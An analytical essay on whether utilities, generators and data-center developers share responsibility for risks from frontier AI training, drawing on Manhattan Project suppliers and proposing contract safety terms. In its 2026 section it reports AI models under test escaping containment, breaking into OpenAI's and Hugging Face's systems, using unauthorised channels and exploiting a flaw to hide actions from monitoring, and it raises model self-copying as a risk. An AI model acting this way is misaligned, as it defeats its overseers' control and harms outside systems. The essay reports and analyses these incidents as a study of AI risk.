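American power companies and builders have supplied a dangerous new technology before. In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that made the first atomic bombs, began building uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, the War Department revealed in 1945 that the main reason for the location was TVA's abundant power.

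Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an engineer on the project, later claimed that Oak Ridge had used a seventh of the country's electricity. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the records and found that the share was about 0.9 percent. The complex's full capacity of 310 megawatts was about 12 percent of TVA's, which may be where Nichols got his fraction. In August 1945, the month of highest use during the war, the complex drew an average of 269 megawatts. Abilene would draw more than four times as much at its full 1.2 gigawatts.

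TVA sold Oak Ridge the same electricity it sold to aluminum plants and aircraft factories, and it built two of its wartime dams largely to supply aluminum production. One uranium plant, K-25, had its own coal-fired power house, which could also take TVA's power, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. TVA generated about 12 billion kilowatt-hours in 1946, as much as in 1945, although the plant that had used most of Oak Ridge's electricity wound down after the war. Other users seem to have quickly taken up much of the power.

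Even TVA's chairman did not know what Oak Ridge was making until the bombs fell on Japan, according to TVA's *Powering World War II*. Yet a biographical page from TVA says David Lilienthal, its wartime chairman, helped choose the site. Both accounts could be true if he knew that the Army wanted a great deal of power for a secret project but did not know its purpose. TVA's leaders would then have chosen to support the war without choosing to support the bomb. Lilienthal later headed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the weapons program. He resigned rather than support the hydrogen bomb, according to Y-12's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge*.

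The chemical company DuPont knew much more. In the fall of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, asked it to design, build and operate the plants that would make plutonium. He told its executives that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on them. They hesitated. After some of their best engineers spent a week reviewing the research, the company judged the odds of regular production by 1945 to be poor, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont recalled in an account from the Nuclear Museum that once the executives heard the President wanted the project, it became "a question of patriotic duty".

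DuPont then set unusual terms for its work, which was mostly at Hanford, Washington. Critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents. It insisted on complete control and, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, asked the government for the greatest possible protection against losses. As soon as the war ended, it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it left Hanford in 1946 despite a plea from the Secretary of War. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked for its help again in 1950, Greenewalt, by then its president, demanded full responsibility for the new reactors and a letter from President Truman confirming their importance to national security. DuPont agreed to build what *Time* called the hydrogen bomb plant, again for a fee of one dollar.

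DuPont's one-dollar fee was a defense against the charge of profiteering, but it did not make the company's contribution any smaller. Groves thought that nobody else could do the work, and the reactors at Hanford were built only to make plutonium. Bazargan's main thesis is that some war profiteers, such as those who trade in goods that an army has seized from civilians, can owe the victims restitution even if they contributed nothing to the war. Since profit and contribution can each occur without the other, a utility cannot rebut a charge of complicity by showing that it sells power to a laboratory at cost.

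DuPont both built and ran the reactors, so it was more closely involved in making the bomb than Crusoe or Georgia Power is in training a model. Oracle may be DuPont's nearest counterpart at Abilene.

The best precedent for SoftBank's campus comes from the same site. In August 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission chose Pike County for a new uranium plant, partly because so much power was available there, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum. A group of private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation, or OVEC, to supply the plant. They agreed to build two coal-fired power stations on the Ohio River, with a total of eleven 200-megawatt generators. In Law Insider's copy of the 1952 contract, the plant's expected demand rises from 0.8 megawatts that October to 1,800 megawatts four years later. Nuclear weapons production already used at least 2.5 percent of the country's electricity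 in 1953, according to American Heritage.

These utilities could not claim that they didn't know what the power was for. Their contract cited the Atomic Energy Act and "the common defense and security", and Time reported that they had "jumped at the chance" to power an "atomic bomb plant". They were probably also replaceable. The Commission had contracted with both TVA and a group of five private utilities for a similar plant at Paducah, Kentucky, according to a Time article about the race between them.

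OVEC's stations were as dedicated as any power plant for AI, but the Portsmouth uranium plant started its first production units in September 1954, before either station was running. The contract provided for power from the owners' existing systems until the stations were ready, so the plant enriched its first uranium with ordinary grid electricity, which worked just as well. This supports Fabre's point that a generic supply can contribute as much as a special one.

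The stations' power also turned out to have other uses. The contract gave them an outlet for any power the uranium plant did not need. In the mid-1960s the uranium plant switched from military work to making fuel for nuclear power stations, according to the timeline in *Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The government ended the contract in 2003, and OVEC reports that its whole capacity has been available to its sponsoring utilities since then, under an agreement that runs to 2040. AEP had the largest stake in OVEC in 1952, when it was called American Gas and Electric, and still does. It will now build the lines for SoftBank's campus.

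In 1956 the stations supplied a plant that enriched uranium for bombs, and decades of other use do not change that. Likewise, SoftBank's gas plant would not be an ordinary public service today just because it could later supply homes in Ohio. Asset specificity, though useful for judging what a supplier stands to lose, is a poor guide to whether it took part.

The comparison with the bomb is imperfect, and some of the differences favor the earlier suppliers. TVA, DuPont and OVEC worked for an elected government, in a war or under the threat of one, and that government had decided to accept the danger. A builder at Abilene serves a private AI laboratory, which has less authority to take risks on the public's behalf, and no public body has made a similar decision about its models. Other differences favor today's suppliers. The laboratory hopes its models will never hurt anyone, whereas the government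 wanted its uranium and plutonium for weapons that could destroy cities.

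## Is there a wrong to contribute to, and what do suppliers know of it?

A supplier can be complicit only in someone else's wrongdoing, and a laboratory that hopes its models will never hurt anyone may not be doing wrong. If frontier training is reasonable, the companies that power it are not complicit, even if what they supply is scarce or specialized.

No AI model has caused a catastrophe so far. The argument that suppliers are participants in a wrong therefore depends on whether it can be wrong to expose people to a danger that never materializes, whether laboratories are exposing people to danger, and whether a power company or data-center developer ought to know it.

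### How imposing a risk can be wrong

A drunk driver does wrong even if he hits no one. One explanation is that drunk driving does more harm than good on average, because saving a taxi fare is not worth the deaths it causes. Another is that he gambled with other people's lives for his own convenience. A pedestrian who learned of it later could complain about how he had treated her, even though she was unhurt. The two explanations can lead to different conclusions when a risk to a few people benefits many others. If a company secretly tested a vaccine on a village and the vaccine went on to save thousands of lives, the results might be good on average, but the villagers would still have a strong complaint.

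Neither explanation implies that every risk is wrong. A sober driver may also kill someone, and an airliner may crash into a house. People accept these risks because they are small, drivers and airlines take precautions, and nearly everyone exposed benefits from roads and air travel. Frontier training is harder to judge because people disagree about how large its risks are, whether the precautions are adequate, and how many of the people exposed will benefit.

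The simplest difficulty is that the people frontier AI training could endanger have not consented to the risk. Accepting ChatGPT's terms of service does not mean accepting a chance of an engineered pandemic, and people who have never used it would face the same danger. A laboratory can't ask eight billion people for permission. Elected governments could decide on their behalf, but their approvals of data-center campuses so far have not covered the danger of the models.

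People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which the moratorium bill quotes, is for human extinction, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a single number is misleading, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he compares it to imagining that developers roll "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. The objection seems fair, since nobody has shown that careful developers can make the risk very small, though it is plausible that they can reduce it.

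The expected benefits matter because delay has victims too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying AI by a year would cost 100,000 lives and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than

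100,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent will think a year of safety work could easily achieve the required reduction in risk, while someone who puts it at one in a million will think this impossible, because the total risk is smaller than the reduction. People with the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a training run. The calculation also leaves out consent, as the vaccine example does.

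Precautions may be the best place to look for a wrong, because judging them requires less agreement about how likely harm is. If a laboratory could easily make a run much safer and doesn't, it acts recklessly even on a fairly optimistic estimate of the danger. Courts often judge carelessness similarly, by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. By this standard, whether a training run is wrong may depend on what the laboratory did beforehand.

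Laboratories also defend their work by arguing that their rivals would be worse. Amodei says that declining to build AI might leave it to authoritarian governments, and that a careful company can improve the whole industry's conduct. Every competitor can make the same argument about the others. Each laboratory may be doing the best it can in a race that endangers everyone, much as fishermen can empty a lake although none of them could save it by staying at home. A company that powered several laboratories would then be contributing to something dangerous without a clear wrongdoer to be complicit with, a situation that the usual idea of complicity fits badly.

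### What suppliers could read in 2026

Before the summer of 2026, most warnings about AI catastrophe were predictions. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on August 26. OpenAI had been testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's.

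Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behavior first emerged in May. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as people intend) as of security.

Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is much less certain than the incident, which is solid evidence that a leading laboratory failed to contain models it was testing. The incident happened before any release, so a data-center campus can be the source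 of a danger even if the public never uses the model.

A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Fortune (2026) describes the letter as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's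 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei went further and said companies must slow down now. He said models had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training.

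Laboratories did halt some training, though. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after tightening security, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

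On November 30 Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Earlier that month METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Also on November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that no laboratory should pass certain levels of capability until it has shown its safeguards are sufficient.

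A pause is evidence of danger, but also of some care. A driver who stops because he feels drowsy has admitted that he was a risk, but he is behaving better than one who drives on. The training that followed the pauses therefore wasn't necessarily reckless. But the pauses show that the laboratories have sometimes thought it wrong to continue without better safeguards, so a supplier can't assume that every legal run is safe.

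### Doubts about the danger and the slowdown

Many people reject a slowdown without denying the danger. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on the September essay, reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If Musk is right, suppliers would go on powering the same training.

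Amodei considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Some critics think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Others distrust the people giving the warnings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks the industry should not regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Caution did not seem to hurt the company with investors. Its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, although other news may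 have contributed. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the Hugging Face report, in which OpenAI described an embarrassing failure of its own.

A more basic objection is that catastrophe is remote. The July attack hurt nobody, and a model that can break into a poorly secured system is far from being able to kill millions of people. Defenders might add that software companies constantly find and fix flaws, and that the incident led to better security, much as aviation accidents have made flying safer. Some people in the industry also regret the alarm. According to El Cronista's *Billones en juego*, Vik Bajaj, who jointly runs the AI start-up Prometheus, complained at a *Financial Times* conference in November that his profession had spent two years telling people AI would take their jobs and had lately been flirting with the idea that it is an existential crisis.

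These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a catastrophe is likely, but not for dismissing the possibility. The warnings come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the customers whose training the suppliers power. These companies may well have dealt with the dangers they describe, but their warnings give suppliers a reason to ask.

### What each supplier can see

Contracts for these campuses are mostly confidential, so the table below infers what suppliers know from what they need for their work.

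| Supplier | What it normally knows | What it normally doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The customer, the maximum load, the dates, how the load varies | Which model the laboratory is training, and with what safeguards |
| Owner of an on-site power plant | The same, usually for one customer | The same |
| Data-center developer | The tenant, the weight, power and cooling of the racks, the layout of the buildings | Which model, when a run begins, and with what safeguards |
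| Owner of the chips, such as Oracle | The hardware, the network, roughly how busy the chips are | The model's dangerous abilities and the laboratory's safeguards |

A power company with detailed meter readings might be able to guess when a large training run begins, because training causes swings in demand. It could not tell from the readings whether the laboratory was training its most capable model or a harmless one. It might not notice a pause either, because the laboratory could use the chips for other work. Oracle named GPT-6 Astra as a model trained at Abilene only after OpenAI had trained it, too late for anyone who might have wanted to ask about its safeguards.

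Safeguards are hard to judge even for experts. OpenAI said in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If OpenAI can't tell how careful Anthropic is, a utility such as Georgia Power can't either. METR and Redwood Research had privileged access to OpenAI's systems but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

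Suppliers can more easily find out what the laboratories have promised and what outside evaluators have published about them. They can do this without understanding machine learning, just as a bank can ask whether a borrower's factory has passed inspection without understanding chemistry.

### What suppliers have said about AI's dangers

No utility, merchant generator or independent developer appears to have spoken publicly about the catastrophic risks of the models it helps to train, though a statement may exist in a speech or transcript that attracted little attention. The clearest exceptions are AI laboratories that also build data centers, such as OpenAI, which is developing its own campus in Georgia.

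When energy companies and developers discuss opposition to data centers, they talk about their neighbors. At the November conference, Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's new-energies division, said that projects would meet resistance unless communities really benefited from them. Adam Eaton, chief executive of the British developer Virtus Data Centres, recalled that customers used to want secrecy, so his company put no logos or even numbers on its buildings. He said the industry now had to do more to inform communities. In El Cronista's account, neither man's remarks concerned what the models might do.

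The trade press usually treats a slowdown as a financial problem. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the November elections had put 191 gigawatts of planned data centers at new risk, with the greatest exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Even people in the energy debate who want AI to slow down tend to have other reasons. The Straits Times' *AI boom could increase reliance on fossil fuels, strain grids* reported that observers at that month's UN climate conference in Turkey echoed Amodei's call because they feared higher emissions, strained grids and more expensive electricity.

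Utilities think about the reliability of the AI they use themselves. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, described companies that use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. They haven't used it more widely because its results are uneven and they can't audit them. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Utilities that worry about this in their own operations could understand a similar worry about a customer's operations.

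Executives' silence doesn't prove that they are indifferent. They may have discussed the danger privately, or reporters may never have asked them about it. A company also has obvious reasons not to speculate in public about whether its largest customer might cause a disaster.

### Ignorance and willful blindness

Suppliers can know what a campus is for without knowing that the work is dangerous. The builder of a campus for OpenAI knows that frontier training is likely to happen there. Whether it also knows of the danger depends partly on when it signed. Crusoe began work at Abilene in June 2024, when the main public warnings were letters and predictions. SB Energy agreed to the Ohio lease in August 2026, after the intrusion and the employees' letter had become public. Crusoe's earlier date is only a partial excuse, because a company that is still building or supplying a campus can learn of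 the danger after it signs.

Even a well-informed supplier knows only that frontier training is dangerous in general, whereas the friend who hands over her car keys can see that this particular driver is drunk. The Bureau of Narcotics warned the drug wholesaler Direct Sales, but no government agency appears to have warned a power company that a particular laboratory is reckless, and the laboratory's electricity use wouldn't show it. Most suppliers therefore probably don't know enough to be knowing accomplices, even if some of the training they power is wrong.

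Suppliers could still be willfully blind. In law, roughly, a person is willfully blind if she believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Courts often treat her as if she knew, since otherwise people could escape blame by arranging not to find out. A typical example is a driver who is paid to carry a sealed suitcase across a border, suspects it contains drugs, and takes care not to look.

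An executive would come close to this if she read the reports about Hugging Face, concluded that her tenant was probably taking unacceptable risks, and told her staff not to ask about safety so that nobody could later say the company had known. Most suppliers probably haven't done that. A utility engineer who never asks about safeguards because no form requires it isn't deliberately avoiding knowledge. There is no public evidence that any supplier has deliberately avoided finding out, though such evidence would mostly be in internal emails.

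Ordinary negligence, which means failing to find out something one should have, lies between innocent ignorance and willful blindness. It is the more realistic criticism of a developer with one tenant. Such a developer could ask whether outside evaluators are working inside the laboratory, as Amodei and Sam Altman have both promised, and whether those evaluators have reported problems that the laboratory has not fixed. A developer might not have known what to ask before the summer of 2026, but one that signs a lease now without asking has a much weaker excuse. The same applies to a utility dealing with its few largest customers.

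## What power companies and builders can refuse, require or stop

Asking a laboratory about its safeguards is useful only if the supplier can act on a bad answer. The supplier might refuse to sign, sign with conditions, stop supplying at the next opportunity, or cut the campus off. Its freedom to do these things depends on what kind of company it is, and most suppliers lose much of that freedom once they sign.

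### Whether to sign

A utility has the least freedom to refuse a customer, because its duty to serve usually requires it to connect anyone who will pay the cost. AJC's *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (2026) notes that data centers and some factories in Georgia can choose their power supplier, while households cannot. Georgia law gives them that choice once, when they first connect. OpenAI could therefore have chosen another supplier, which weakens the moral argument that Georgia Power had to accept it, though the utility might still have broken the law by turning away a customer that had chosen it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a utility may refuse such a customer over AI safety.

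The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees high-voltage transmission and wholesale power sales, is trying to get large users connected faster. The states oversee most sales to final customers. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The orders cover users of 20 megawatts or more, who will pay a larger share of the cost of grid upgrades, according to Hissom, a utility accountant. FERC wants connections to be "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory", as quoted in the Troutman Energy Report. A grid operator that delayed connecting a data-center campus because it distrusted the AI laboratory would be working against that aim.

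A merchant generator can choose its customers. Grist's *Why Google is paying to upgrade nuclear power plants* reports that Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, has chosen to make deals with Google and Amazon. FERC limits how such a company can supply a data center, but doesn't stop it from refusing to. In PJM's territory, an existing plant cannot take capacity away from the grid to serve a data center beside it until the necessary network upgrades are working, and the plant's owner has to pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

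Developers and contractors are just as free to refuse at this stage. A developer can look for another tenant, and a contractor can decline to bid. A contractor's refusal will usually matter less, because the developer can often hire another firm. A subcontractor that lays cable may not know which laboratory will use the building.

### What utilities demand from large customers

A utility that can't refuse a customer can still set terms for serving it. If the utility builds a power plant and lines for a data-center campus that closes early or never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. Large-load tariffs are meant to prevent this, and WKMS's *TVA will consider a new electricity rate for data centers this week* (2026) counts 36 states with such policies in place or pending.

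The environmental group NRDC and two allies surveyed the usual terms in a letter to Georgia's Public Service Commission (NRDC, 2026). The customer commits to a long contract, and at least six tariffs require fifteen years or more. It typically pays for 75 to 100 percent of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. If it leaves early, it usually owes the minimum charges for the rest of the term.

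The customer also has to put up collateral. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, asks for $1.5 million per megawatt and reduces that by up to 70 percent for customers with good credit. On those terms, the customer for a campus the size of OpenAI's in Georgia would have to put up between $1.4 billion and $4.8 billion. Some utilities let a customer slowly reduce the capacity it has reserved. Appalachian Power allows a 20 percent cut in the eighth year with three and a half years' notice, while AEP Ohio allows none.

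TVA, the federal agency that powered Oak Ridge, has a simpler tariff. From October 1, 2026, it is raising data centers' rates by about 10 percent over three years and adding an upfront cost for large customers, according to BPR's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026). Critics complained that TVA had not explained who would pay for equipment that a departing data center left behind. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) also reports an extra charge above 5 megawatts, and says the board approved the change after seeing one slide and asking no questions. By late November TVA was promoting a $1.7 billion data-center deal under the new tariff, according to DiGangi's *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (2026).

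TVA's board also regulates the utility, so the board could add a safety condition without persuading a state commission. It seems unlikely to do so, since President Trump appointed most of its members and opposes slowing AI down.

### Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI

Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI is a good example of what a utility can demand from a laboratory, although Georgia Power blacked out the entire public version. The contract runs for 25 years, according to Georgia Power (2026). OpenAI pays for its infrastructure. It also lets the utility cut up to 1,000 of the campus's 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, so the utility can build fewer power plants for future growth. Utility Dive reported that Chris Womack, the chief executive of Southern Company, told investors this was the company's first data-center contract with such a term.

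Under Georgia's rules for users of 100 megawatts or more, the commission's staff may object to a contract that doesn't protect other customers from the costs. In mid-August the staff threatened to object unless Georgia Power agreed to changes, and the threat alone won concessions in about two weeks. The company got more time, and on August 26, about an hour before the deadline, it filed a joint statement with the staff, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). In it, Georgia Power promised not to charge other customers for lost revenue if a data center ended its contract early, to tell the commission within 15 days if one did, and to publish reports on its large customers twice a year.

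None of the public accounts of the contract, including the announcements from Georgia Power and OpenAI, mentions a term about AI safety. OpenAI's promised yearly audit covers local matters such as bills, water and community benefits. In the joint letter, which the Georgia Public Service Commission has put online, the staff say they do not object because Georgia Power's large-load contracts protect other customers from the costs. The critics didn't raise AI safety either. NRDC and its allies listed eight kinds of term they wanted the commission to make public, from the contract's length to its collateral, and none concerned the models. The redacted parts could contain a safety term, but the companies would have had good reason to announce one, since it would make them both look responsible.

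The contract shows that a utility can get a laboratory to accept demanding terms to protect the grid. It is weaker evidence that a utility could get safety terms, because OpenAI benefits from flexibility: a campus that can cut its demand is easier to connect. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) describes developers and utilities trading flexibility for faster connection. OpenAI has since made flexibility a general policy through its Grid Protectors Program, which will seek agreements on how much each future American campus can cut its demand, how quickly and for how long, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). A safety audit frees up no electricity, so a utility that asked for one would have less to offer in return.

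Local opinion might supply the missing pressure for a safety term. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) that companies will get approval for data-center projects only if they do right by the communities around them. So far those communities have asked mostly about bills, water and pollution. If they also asked how OpenAI tests its models, the company would have a practical reason to agree to such a term.

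### Ending the supply

Every supplier has less freedom to withdraw once it has signed a contract. If Georgia Power decides in the tenth year that OpenAI is reckless, it can't leave unless a clause allows it to. The duty to serve continues after connection, and the usual grounds for disconnection are unpaid bills and unsafe equipment. The utility also has a financial reason to stay, because it is counting on 25 years of payments to cover what it builds.

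A merchant generator can decline to renew a contract but can rarely end one early unless the buyer breaks it. A developer, as landlord, can end the lease if the tenant defaults as the lease defines it. Its lenders may also have to agree, because the rent repays their loans. A contractor can stop work if the developer doesn't pay or the site is dangerous, but it can't control what happens in the building after handing it over.

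| Supplier | Can it refuse to sign? | Can it set safety terms? | Can it stop after signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Rarely, because of the duty to serve | Probably only with its regulator's approval | For unpaid bills, unsafe equipment or a grid emergency |
| Merchant generator | Yes | Yes, if the buyer accepts them | When the contract ends or the buyer breaks it |
| Developer | Yes | Yes, if the tenant accepts them | If the tenant breaks the lease; it can also decline to expand the campus |
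| Contractor | Yes | Hardly, since its contract is usually with the developer | For non-payment or a dangerous site, until it hands over the building |

A laboratory that wants another building or another 500 megawatts at a site it already uses must negotiate again with its suppliers. They can refuse the new work, and by then moving elsewhere would be expensive for the laboratory.

### Cutting power to a training run

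Curtailment is a temporary cut in the production or use of electricity to relieve stress on the grid. Texas made it compulsory for new large users in a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. Users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during shortages so severe that other customers are being cut off too. As an emergency approaches, the grid operator can also require them to switch to backup generators or reduce their demand. The law is meant to keep the grid reliable, and it gives nobody the authority to cut off a laboratory because of what it is training.

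A training run can survive a power interruption because the laboratory regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. If the power fails without warning, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart thousands of chips. With a few minutes' warning, or batteries to cover those minutes, engineers can save a new checkpoint and lose little except time.

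Operators still resist interruptions because delays are expensive. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) write in *From Barrier to Bridge* that programs that pay customers to cut demand typically offer $30 to $50 per kilowatt per year. The researchers call this trivial compared with the cost of delaying a model that could earn billions of dollars.

They may exaggerate the problem for short cuts. At those rates, 1,000 megawatts of flexibility would earn $30 million to $50 million a year. On the earlier rough estimate for Abilene, chips drawing that much power lose about $3.3 billion of their value a year, or nearly $400,000 an hour, so the payments would cover three to five days of idle chips. Cuts totaling only 22 hours a year might be enough to free up a great deal of grid capacity. A laboratory could reasonably accept brief cuts, as OpenAI has done. But a three-month safety stop would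 cost it more than $800 million for the same chips, not counting lost sales, and no laboratory would lightly let a supplier impose one.

Curtailment is also a poor way to stop a particular run. If Georgia Power cut OpenAI's campus by 1,000 megawatts, OpenAI would still have 2,200 and would presumably keep its most important training run going. Once the shortage passed, any run it had stopped would resume from its last checkpoint.

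Suddenly cutting power to a whole campus would be dangerous. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia made about 1.5 gigawatts of data centers disconnect within seconds, which regulators compared to the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant (described by Bashir and colleagues). Cutting the power also might not help in an AI emergency. If a model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, a blackout would leave those copies running and could shut down the systems that the laboratory's staff were using to trace them. A utility should therefore be ready to carry out a lawful order to disconnect a campus, but it is badly placed to decide whether a campus should be disconnected.

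On-site power makes a utility's threat weaker still. Colossus 2, in Memphis, began operating in January 2026 and relied on gas turbines until TVA connected it to the grid late in the year. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports Elon Musk's claim that the connection will bring almost a gigawatt, a figure TVA did not confirm. In November, regulators upheld SpaceX's permit for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. If TVA disconnected the campus, SpaceX could probably keep much of it running on gas. The companies with leverage over such a campus are then its gas supplier and the owner of its power plant, which may be the laboratory itself.

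TVA doesn't appear to have wanted leverage over the project anyway. Its public message welcomed SpaceX and said the project would "help the US lead in Super Intelligence". A utility that takes some credit for what the computing may achieve can't easily say that the purpose of the computing doesn't concern it.

### A safety condition in plain words

Suppliers have most of their influence before they sign, so anything they want from a laboratory has to go into the contract. A modest safety condition could read as follows.

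1. Every year, an outside evaluator publishes a report on whether the laboratory has followed its own safety policy.
2. The laboratory tells the supplier within 15 days about any serious incident at the site, such as a model escaping the controls meant to contain it. If the incident may have reached the supplier's own computers, the laboratory tells it at once.
3. The supplier charges no penalty when the laboratory pauses training for safety, but the laboratory still pays any costs that would otherwise fall on other customers.
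4. If the laboratory misses a report or conceals an incident, and does not put this right within 90 days, the supplier may withhold the next building or the next block of power until it does. It may not cut off what it already supplies.

The 15 days match the notice that Georgia Power now gives its commission when a large customer cancels. The second half of the third clause reflects Georgia's order on large loads, which requires the utility to protect existing customers from the cost of adding new ones. A full exemption from minimum bills during a safety pause could break that rule. The fourth clause relies on power and buildings arriving in stages, as they will in Georgia between 2028 and 2032. Withholding a stage slows the laboratory's growth without causing a blackout or cutting off people who use its existing models.

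The condition must also bind the laboratory, because a safety promise does little if the only company that signs it is a holding company that owns the buildings. NRDC's letter notes that Meta won approval in Louisiana for three new gas plants, partly by guaranteeing that other customers would not have to pay for the project. On the same day, Meta sold 80 percent of its ownership in a data center, which would let it leave in as little as four years.

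Laboratories might not find this condition hard to accept. Amodei and Altman have already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI has agreed to a public audit of its promises in Georgia. Much of the condition would make such voluntary promises contractual. This limits what the condition could achieve, since a laboratory could meet it by following a weak safety policy. But a laboratory that falls behind a rival can drop a voluntary promise with little consequence, whereas it would lose its next building if it broke a contractual one.

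### Objections to the condition

One obstacle to requiring an audit is the ban on undue discrimination by utilities. FERC similarly requires transmission rules to be "not unduly discriminatory or preferential" (Blank Rome, *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*). A condition that applied to every customer above a certain size that trains frontier models would at least treat competing laboratories alike. The harder problem is that accepted reasons for special terms concern the cost and reliability of service, so a state commission could well decide it has no authority to approve the audit.

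The duty to report incidents is easier to defend. When a laboratory suddenly pauses a large run, hundreds of megawatts of demand may disappear, and the utility needs to know when that might happen. Agreements to cut demand at short notice also require fast communication between the utility and the campus, probably through a direct link between their control systems. The utility would then have an ordinary security reason to ask whether the laboratory's models have been breaking into other people's computers. These reasons would not justify the whole condition, but they might persuade a commission to approve a notice requirement even if it would reject an audit. Developers and merchant generators face fewer legal obstacles, because a private company can generally set any lawful terms its customer will accept.

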